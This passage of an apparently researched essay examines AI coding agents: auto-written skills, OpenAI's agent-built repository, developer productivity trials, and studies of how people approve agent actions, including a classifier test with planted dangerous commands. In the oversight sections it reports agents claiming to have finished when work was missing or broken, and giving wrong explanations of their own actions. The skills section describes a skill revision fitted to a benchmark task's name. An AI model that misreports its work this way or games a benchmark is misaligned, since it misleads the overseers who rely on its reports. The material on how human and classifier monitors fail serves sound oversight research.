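The obvious explanation is that a skill improves when its author sees what happens in real attempts. SkillEvolver's scores fit this explanation. A skill from a single model call scored 32.0%, compared with 48.2% after four attempts at the training task and 56.9% after four more with the skill installed. Tao and colleagues varied the number of versions their agent could try. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% with one new version and 82.5% with up to eight. They picked tasks on which the method had already worked well, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

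But running a skill and revising it isn't always enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the adapted skill-creator also tried each skill on the training task and revised it twice. It reached only 33.9%, at $6.97 per task compared with $3.92 for SkillEvolver. One important difference is that a model graded these attempts using criteria from another model, while SkillEvolver used the task's actual tests. A reliable test result probably matters more than the number of revisions.

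SkillEvolver also benefited from writing no skill for the 20 of 83 tasks that Claude Code could already solve, which kept the unaided score on them. The adapted skill-creator wrote skills for tasks in this group, and its pass rate there was 45%, about half the unaided rate. This could account for roughly 10 of the 23 points between the two methods. An engineer should therefore try a task without a skill first, and write one only if the agent fails.

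The second round added 8.7 points for only $0.28 more per task, but it also doubled the number of practice attempts from four to eight. Nobody tested a single round with eight attempts, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. In a task about detecting fraudulent invoices, the second round lowered the pass rate from 60% to 40%, because the agent kept strengthening its fix for one error and neglected another.

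### How fair is the comparison with curated skills?

The automatic methods used training tasks that closely resembled the test tasks. For each test task, a program generated a training task with the same test format and kind of output, but different data and file names. Tao and colleagues used these training tasks too. If the attempts left a question open, SkillEvolver's agent could also read the training task's tests, and then the reference solution if the tests didn't settle it. The people who produced the curated skills were providing guidance for a whole class of problems, without a graded practice version of each one.

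Such close practice can produce a skill that suits the benchmark better than everyday work. In a household-planning task, agents kept failing because they never loaded the skill. The revision left the body of the skill unchanged but gave it a new description, which named the benchmark task and the error message the agents had run into. The pass rate rose from 0% to 100%. An engineer's next planning problem won't have the benchmark task's name, so the new description may not lead an agent to load the skill.

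A larger difference between practice and test can make a skill harmful. SkillEvolver learned form-filling from a medical questionnaire, where it was right to leave a field empty if the patient's description didn't mention it. The test used a California court form, on which some boxes need an explicit "no". Claude Code filled in forms successfully in all four attempts without a skill, but failed the court form in all five with one. The second round made the mistake worse because it used the same questionnaire.

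These methods therefore suit a job that recurs in a similar form, like the nightly sorting of test failures. The engineer could let an agent revise the sorting skill using some of her 200 old failures and test it on failures from a later month, making sure both groups include bugs caused by overlapping operations. Otherwise, the three-reruns rule could remain after every revision.

The curated skills were also never revised to correct what Claude Code or Codex had misread. The choice of tasks did favour them, because reviewers ran agents with and without the skills and kept only tasks where they made a difference. People may not have written all of the text in these skills, since some came from public repositories and the benchmark checked only the task instructions for AI-written text. The experiments therefore compare skills revised for one task with general skills that were not revised,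 and can't settle whether AI systems write better skills than people do. The cost may matter more to a team, because $4 pays for very little of an expert's time.

### Where curated skills still win

SkillEvolver's skills led the curated ones by 13 points, but the task-by-task results were fairly even. Its skills did better on 24 tasks, equally well on 38 and worse on 21. Skill∞ led by 4.3 points, much of which came from five mathematics tasks where it scored 92% and the curated skills 40%. Without those five, its lead shrinks to 1.3 points. On the 14 software engineering tasks, the most relevant here, Skill∞ led by 65.7% to 47.1%.

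In the same experiment, the curated skills were well ahead in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%) and also led in natural science and finance. But SkillEvolver's developers reported a lead over the curated skills in all three fields. Each field had only 7 to 14 tasks, so these results are a poor guide to which kind of skill will do better in a given field.

Whether an AI-written skill helps may depend on whether practice attempts can reveal the knowledge the agent lacks. Zhang and colleagues found that curated skills usually did better on tasks with a specialised language or convention. Tao and colleagues examined Skill∞ on tasks that agents failed without help but passed at least 40% of the time with a curated skill. Skill∞ passed 29% of its attempts. A failed test often doesn't reveal the convention an expert would have followed. None of these experiments started with an expert's skill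 and revised it against test runs, which might combine the advantages of expert knowledge and practice.

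## Where does the engineers' effort go?

Automatically revising a skill may cost only about $4 in model use, but in everyday work somebody has to collect the practice tasks and decide what counts as success. This kind of work can fill an engineer's day when agents write everything in a repository, as a team at OpenAI found when it banned hand-written code.

### A million lines that nobody typed

The experiment described in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex generated the first files, including AGENTS.md, from a few templates. Five months later the repository held about a million lines across the product, tests, documentation and internal tools. The team had merged about 1,500 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before they enter the main code. The team started with three engineers and later grew to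 seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

These figures come to about 670 lines per pull request. At the reported average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer was responsible for more than 2,300 new lines daily. Reading them all at 500 lines an hour would take more than four and a half hours a day. The team doesn't require this. People may review a pull request, but agents do almost all the reviewing, and Codex often merges its own changes.

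The engineers spent much of their time finding out why agents got stuck. Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. When a task failed, an engineer asked what was missing and had Codex add it. For example, testing the product by hand became a bottleneck, so the team enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. An engineer could then ask Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it did.

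They also had to make the repository readable to agents. The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file, but it took up context needed for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of designs, plans and other documents. A decision made in a chat thread doesn't affect agents until someone records it in the repository, so the team kept moving such knowledge there. Automatic checks enforce the folder's structure, and an agent runs regularly to find documents that no longer match the code. Even this agent might miss the false remark about the payments tests in the nightly job, because the evidence against it is in an outage record, not in the code.

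Other rules keep the program's structure consistent. The team divided each area of the product into layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. *Linters*, programs that check code against rules, reject violations. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the violations. Lopopolo notes that companies usually postpone such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers.

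The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, removing what they called "AI slop", because Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. They later wrote their preferences down as rules, and scheduled Codex tasks now search for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

### What OpenAI's account can't show

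Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. No second team built the same product for comparison, and he gives no record of hours or count of defects. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in the result, as Böckeler (2026) points out in *Harness Engineering*. She adds that the measures described are mostly about keeping the code maintainable, and that there is no account of how the team verified that the product does what it should. The last criticism is slightly too strong, since Lopopolo does describe Codex reproducing bugs and recording videos of the repaired program, but he doesn't report how often those checks were right.

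When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that corrections take little effort when agents work so fast, and he concedes that the policy would be irresponsible in a slower project. But his argument holds only if somebody notices the fault, and a real bug can pass on the second run, as it can under the nightly job's three-reruns rule.

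The team had the advantage of starting from scratch. Böckeler, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, doubts that adding this kind of harness to an old, irregular program would always be worth the effort. She compares it to running a code-analysis tool on one for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results will carry over without similar investment, and says the team doesn't know whether a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

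### Planning and judgement at Amazon and Anthropic

Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's coding product Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026) in *One engineer, 50 agents* that one engineer on her team may run as many as 50 agents at once. Much of the engineers' work is therefore dividing tasks so that agents don't interfere with one another, and writing down the team's conventions. Without this planning, an agent tends to produce something that suits its own task but causes trouble for everyone else.

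Kam's team also decides how much thought to give a choice by asking how hard it would be to undo. Extensions to Kiro are separate from its core, so the team is willing to release many of them quickly. It gives more attention to the design of Kiro's memory, because users will come to rely on it. This is a sensible way to ration human attention, but it depends on someone recognising in time which choices are hard to undo. Doerrfeld also advises managers to track rollbacks and repeated prompts, since people can easily inflate counts of code and pull requests. By that standard, OpenAI's million lines of code are weak evidence of success.

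Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team describes a similar change in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). She recalls reading every permission request carefully in early 2025. She now puts more weight on judging what is worth building, because turning an idea into a product, which used to take six to twelve months, now takes perhaps a week. She makes an exception for infrastructure, where engineers still have to get all the details right.

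The team still works on prompts, too. It recently cut Claude Code's main prompt by 80% for the newest models, which took many tests, and it keeps the full version for older ones. One problem was an instruction to verify every user interface change, which made little sense when a user wanted a quick change of wording. The team also spent more than six months building up automatic code review before it let some changes through without a human reading them. After an incident, engineers work out how the automatic reviewer should have caught the fault and add the case to its tests.

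OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic all sell coding agents, and their engineers can often improve those agents when they fail. The three companies agree about where the effort goes, and their account is believable, but other companies may find the preparation harder and the benefits smaller.

### How 17 developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and grouped the answers into four forms of oversight.

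Some developers set controls in advance by listing actions the agent must never take, ruling out certain code libraries, or maintaining a file of standing instructions, which one called "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control, partly because they relied on prompts for each task and seldom wrote standing instructions. One used an agent that another team had set up and hadn't chosen its model. Developers were also unsure what happened to the data they gave the agents.

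**Joint planning.** Developers drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large task, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give. One compared it to asking for a journey with a stop. The agent would write code for that one stop, while a good engineer would add a setting for how long any stop should last. Another developer found it hard to turn scattered requirements into a coherent prompt in the few seconds people usually spend on one.

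The developers rarely watched agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. They watched for indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time but sounded just as confident when they were. Correcting an agent mid-task was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people watched so little because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, these habits are a poor guide to how people would supervise runs that last six hours.

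Developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of supervision. They were stricter with established systems than with prototypes, where one was happy to let the agent "run wild". Another read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code themselves. One spent quite a while understanding the code just to change a font size. After each correction, the developer had to look through the code again in case the agent had altered something else.

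The developers coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One suggested that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests.
- They skimmed function names, summaries and diagrams, some of which the agent had made for the purpose.
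- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in the programming language Go after about a month's acquaintance with it, having read every line and found that the lines "looked legit".

Each shortcut saves time but can hide a particular kind of error. An agent can depart from its plan, and a diagram can repeat the misunderstanding that produced the code. Tests can miss faults, as they did in the translation of Bun. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

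Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. This explains why careful people use them, but the shortcuts may still be unsafe. The interviews covered only 17 volunteers, mostly from one company, so it would take a survey to establish how common each shortcut is.

### Which tasks still need people

OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete the work its own researchers give them. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers research and the engineering that supports it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures for tasks completed without human help:

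| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different estimated success rates. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second task is closer to ordinary software engineering, so a team outside AI research shouldn't expect a rate of 79%.

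The increase since March has two possible causes. Models improved, and researchers also changed what they delegated. They may have helped agents succeed by getting better at choosing suitable tasks.

An earlier report in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the preceding six months. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, which suggests that researchers did most of it themselves.

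Agents took over some work from people who weren't using them directly. Several OpenAI teams had held regular sessions to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and used the time to improve other systems. This is one of the clearer cases of saved effort, because a person no longer has to provide that help.

By October, the average researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only supervising them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest daily bills at about $23,000. Running times don't measure the quality of the work, however, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about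 agents' research judgement and sloppy output.

### When delegating a task saves time

Suppose a task takes an engineer w hours by hand. If she delegates it, she spends s hours specifying it and c hours checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails she does the whole task herself. Her expected time is then

s + c + (1 − p)·w,

which is less than w only when s + c < p·w.

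If a three-hour task took 15 minutes to specify and 30 minutes to check (all three times are invented), OpenAI's success rates would give these results.

| Agent succeeds unaided | Engineer's expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 hours | None |
| 46% | 2 hours 22 minutes | 21% |
| 79% | 1 hour 23 minutes | 54% |

At a success rate of 25%, specifying and checking use up all the time the engineer saves on writing code. The calculation leaves out the time she could save when a failed attempt contains useful code or needs only a small correction. It also assumes, optimistically, that 30 minutes of checking catches every failure. Skipping the check appears to cut her expected time by half an hour, but a fault she misses may take far longer to repair later.

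The formula also omits the effort of preparing the repository. OpenAI's team spent five months building documents, tools and rules along with the product. Like a meta-agent's search, this preparation is worthwhile only if it is used for many tasks.

### What trials of developers found

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has tried to measure the total directly. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the developers believed it was speeding them up. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' mistake is still relevant because many claims about productivity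 come from people's own estimates.

METR (2026) later published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
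| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero change, so the 18% gain that some people have quoted is not established. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most.

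*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, is consistent with this explanation. It estimates a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But it can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

Agents also make time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and didn't know how many hours to report for each task. Some also told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in the code itself or in how many tests they chose to write. Measuring only time would miss the benefit if an engineer took as long as before but delivered a better-tested program.

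METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

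Evidence from 2026 indicates that many tasks probably take less human time now than they did in early 2025. There is much less evidence that engineers' total effort has fallen, because they seem to use the time they save to attempt more. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in 2026, with more computing power available, and Lopopolo's team added engineers as its output grew.

### Better work or lost practice?

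Wu and Kam see the change as an improvement. Engineers spend less time on routine code and more on deciding what to build, how its parts should fit together and which choices need care. Those decisions affect more of the product than any single function does, and agents can try several designs before the team commits to one.

The opposing argument is that engineers learn to make such decisions partly by writing code. Sumner could correct the agents translating Bun because he knew the program thoroughly. Someone who only approves agents' work may lose such knowledge, or never acquire it, while the volume of code to review grows. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect design, critique and review to become an engineer's central skills, but say final approval still requires technical intuition.

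The interviews show two effects that people could mistake for a loss of skill. The developer who struggled to change a font size was unfamiliar with that particular program, and might have had no trouble in one written by hand. The developer who released a feature in Go had never learned the language well, so there was little skill to lose. Both effects still weaken review. The second is more worrying over time, because an agent lets developers release working code without learning enough to judge it.

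METR's recruitment problem also doesn't show that developers have lost the ability to work without AI, because reluctance to give up a useful tool doesn't measure what someone could do without it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which people who dislike walking can usually still do.

The interviews took place once and didn't test participants' skills, so they can't show a decline in skill. Most of the participants had learned to program years before coding agents existed. The risk is probably greater for new engineers, who may review agents' code before they have written much of their own, but 17 mostly experienced developers are the wrong group for testing this.

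A better test would randomly assign some engineers to keep writing part of their code and others to delegate all of it. After a year, both groups would review the same unfamiliar changes, some with planted faults, and researchers would compare how many faults each group found. Random assignment matters because engineers who choose to keep writing code may already be more careful reviewers. METR's experience suggests that volunteers would be hard to find, though here they would have to give up agents for only some of their work.

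One interviewed developer already does something similar out of necessity. When an agent keeps misunderstanding the task during planning, the developer writes the central piece of code by hand and leaves the rest to the agent.

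## How carefully do people check agents' code and actions?

Engineers who delegate most of their coding have to check a lot of work they didn't do. Psychologists studied this kind of checking long before coding agents existed, mainly in factories and cockpits. They found that people do it badly, mostly for reasons other than laziness.

### Why it is hard to supervise a reliable system

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a human operator watches for trouble. Designers may automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, including making sure that the automatic system is working.

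Attention is the most obvious difficulty. Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

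Operators also lose track of a process they aren't controlling. In plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks this knowledge. Likewise, when an agent interrupts an engineer's other work to ask whether it can run a command, she may not know what it did in the previous forty steps.

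If a computer is used because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The argument is weaker for code, because an engineer can pause the agent for as long as she likes and test its work afterwards. It applies more strongly to actions that take effect immediately, such as deleting a database.

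Better automation can make supervision harder. When a system rarely fails, its operators get little practice at handling failures. For this reason, Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Repeated warnings also lose their effect, even on people who know what to look for. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, had 102 people choose and review phone apps over three weeks. Before starting, they passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, more than a third of which listed a forbidden permission. Participants rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. The final rate was 55% with warnings that always looked the same and 76% with warnings that changed their appearance. Coding agents can ask for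 permission dozens of times in one session, and a much smaller share of their requests is dangerous, so attention probably fades faster than it did in the study.

Evidence from medicine suggests that whether people heed warnings depends more on how many they receive than on how long they have been receiving them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 clinicians whose software reminded them about vaccinations, tests and other care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But their response to six new reminders did not decline over the following months.

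### Faults in code that passes its checks

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when a coding agent's mistakes are not obvious. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The researchers had planned the agent's first answer to each task. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, a fault that the supplied checks missed. To find it, participants had to read the code closely, reconsider the requirements or try their own examples. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

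Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a colleague's assurance that the code looks fine may be weak evidence that it works.

Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although the longer time includes making the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who counted keystrokes or messages to the agent could mistake this useful review time for idleness.

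Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The differences by programming skill give some support to the worry that engineers who stop writing code will become worse at reviewing it, but the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone over time.

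Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, and their confidence did not fall. Practice may explain part of the improvement. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a failed check and then a task with correct code.

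These were short, unfamiliar exercises with nothing at stake. Engineers who know their product should notice more, but they also review much larger changes, often while doing something else.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on action approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

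Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures also make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

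In this experiment, people rarely noticed dangers that the classifier overlooked, so human review would have added little as a second check. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%. Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the research on repeated warnings, but fatigue explains only a small part of the overall result. If everyone had kept blocking at the early rate, testers would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. Some of the decline may also not be fatigue, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

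The more important question is why 83% approved a dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by deleting something, and they may have assumed the environment was disposable. An engineer would probably look harder at a command that could destroy her own team's data, but people also usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The 13.6% is good evidence that people clicking through prompts will approve plainly dangerous commands, but a poor estimate of how often engineers would do so in a system they are responsible for.

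The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at the company. But it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions that agents had actually attempted there. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully.

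Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily believes that people approve too much when an agent interrupts them every few steps, but notes that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. Some independent support comes from an experiment cited by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

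### What people do in everyday use

Claude Code's usage records come from real work, but they are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users do so by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because careful and careless users could have almost the same rate. If one request in 500 were dangerous, someone who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.8% of requests, compared with 100% for someone who never read them.

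Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do pay attention to what the agent should build. The comparison with permission prompts is inexact, though, because a user may reject a plan to change one step she doesn't like rather than to prevent something dangerous.

Permission settings show more clearly when people have chosen not to check an agent's actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or Node, which is almost the same as allowing every command, because a program can also delete files or send data. About 62% of users had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks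 turned off. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment, where an agent can do less damage.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

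This difference is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work, which would raise their rate of harm even if they were careful. The safety systems may also flag attempts that auto mode blocked, and those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. The figures describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm overall.

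Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though testers stopped so few dangerous commands. An engineer who sets aside ten minutes to examine one database change is much more likely to find a mistake than someone answering her fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The usage records don't show whether the people who approve actions quickly are careless in general. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about code review and action approval. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research.

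The survey received 583 submissions, and the researchers rejected almost two-thirds of them. They removed 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks and duplicate answers, 251 because the respondent had finished in under 13 minutes, and 7 after examining them individually. One rejected response contained the phrase "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it. The 13-minute minimum affected only people recruited through social media and referrals. It may have removed some honest fast readers, but the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups.

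In the survey, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of this group also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, the share was 67%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The survey asked developers about seven kinds of action. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. If these habits were unrelated, that share would be around 80% or more, so the habit is concentrated in some developers, who often approve several kinds of action this way.

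Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the exact lines that have changed, were more careful with four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to examine. People who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general.

Developers who knew about agents' risks did not report closer review. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Only 46 developers had heard of no incidents, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Developers of safety-critical systems,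 where the possible consequences of failure include physical harm, also reported less careful approval for six of the seven kinds of action.

The developers gave agents slightly more autonomy in some kinds of work than in others. For example, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% in planning. Across 11 kinds of work, however, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and average differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Neither explained most of the remaining variation, such as one developer trusting agents with tests but not documentation while another did the reverse. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

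These answers are self-reported, and approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake. An engineer who has seen an agent run the same test command a hundred times has little reason to study it again. The survey also didn't ask about rules that approve some actions in advance. Nearly 80% of respondents used Claude Code, which began making auto mode the default for many users in mid-August, so some may have seen few permission prompts in the month they described.

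### Less work, but tiring work

The volume of code helps explain the shortcuts. In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say this, though the association was weak.

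Agents had lightened the workload of 83% of the developers, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the sample reported both. Developers most often found it demanding to understand code they hadn't written, to track changes across files and sessions, and to work without knowing whether the output was correct and complete. Agents' reports are of limited help in judging whether the output is correct and complete, because 41% of developers often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

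Bainbridge anticipated that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder, because the person no longer does the routine work that kept her informed. An engineer who fixes a bug by hand learns how the surrounding code works while doing it. If an agent fixes the bug, she still has to learn this to judge the fix, so a day with less work can be more tiring.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

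A person can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

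Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step can correct the agent at the next prompt and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something looks wrong. This interpretation is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted to turn off the prompts from the start but taken a while to find the setting.

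The users with 750 sessions were also unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. The experienced group also leaves out people who tried Claude Code and gave up. Following the same people over time would show more clearly whether experience changes how they supervise.

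Many respondents to other surveys also reported stepping in. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

People who watch agents are mostly making sure that the work is what they wanted. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the largest group, at 32%, supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

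### Carelessness or a sensible shift of attention?

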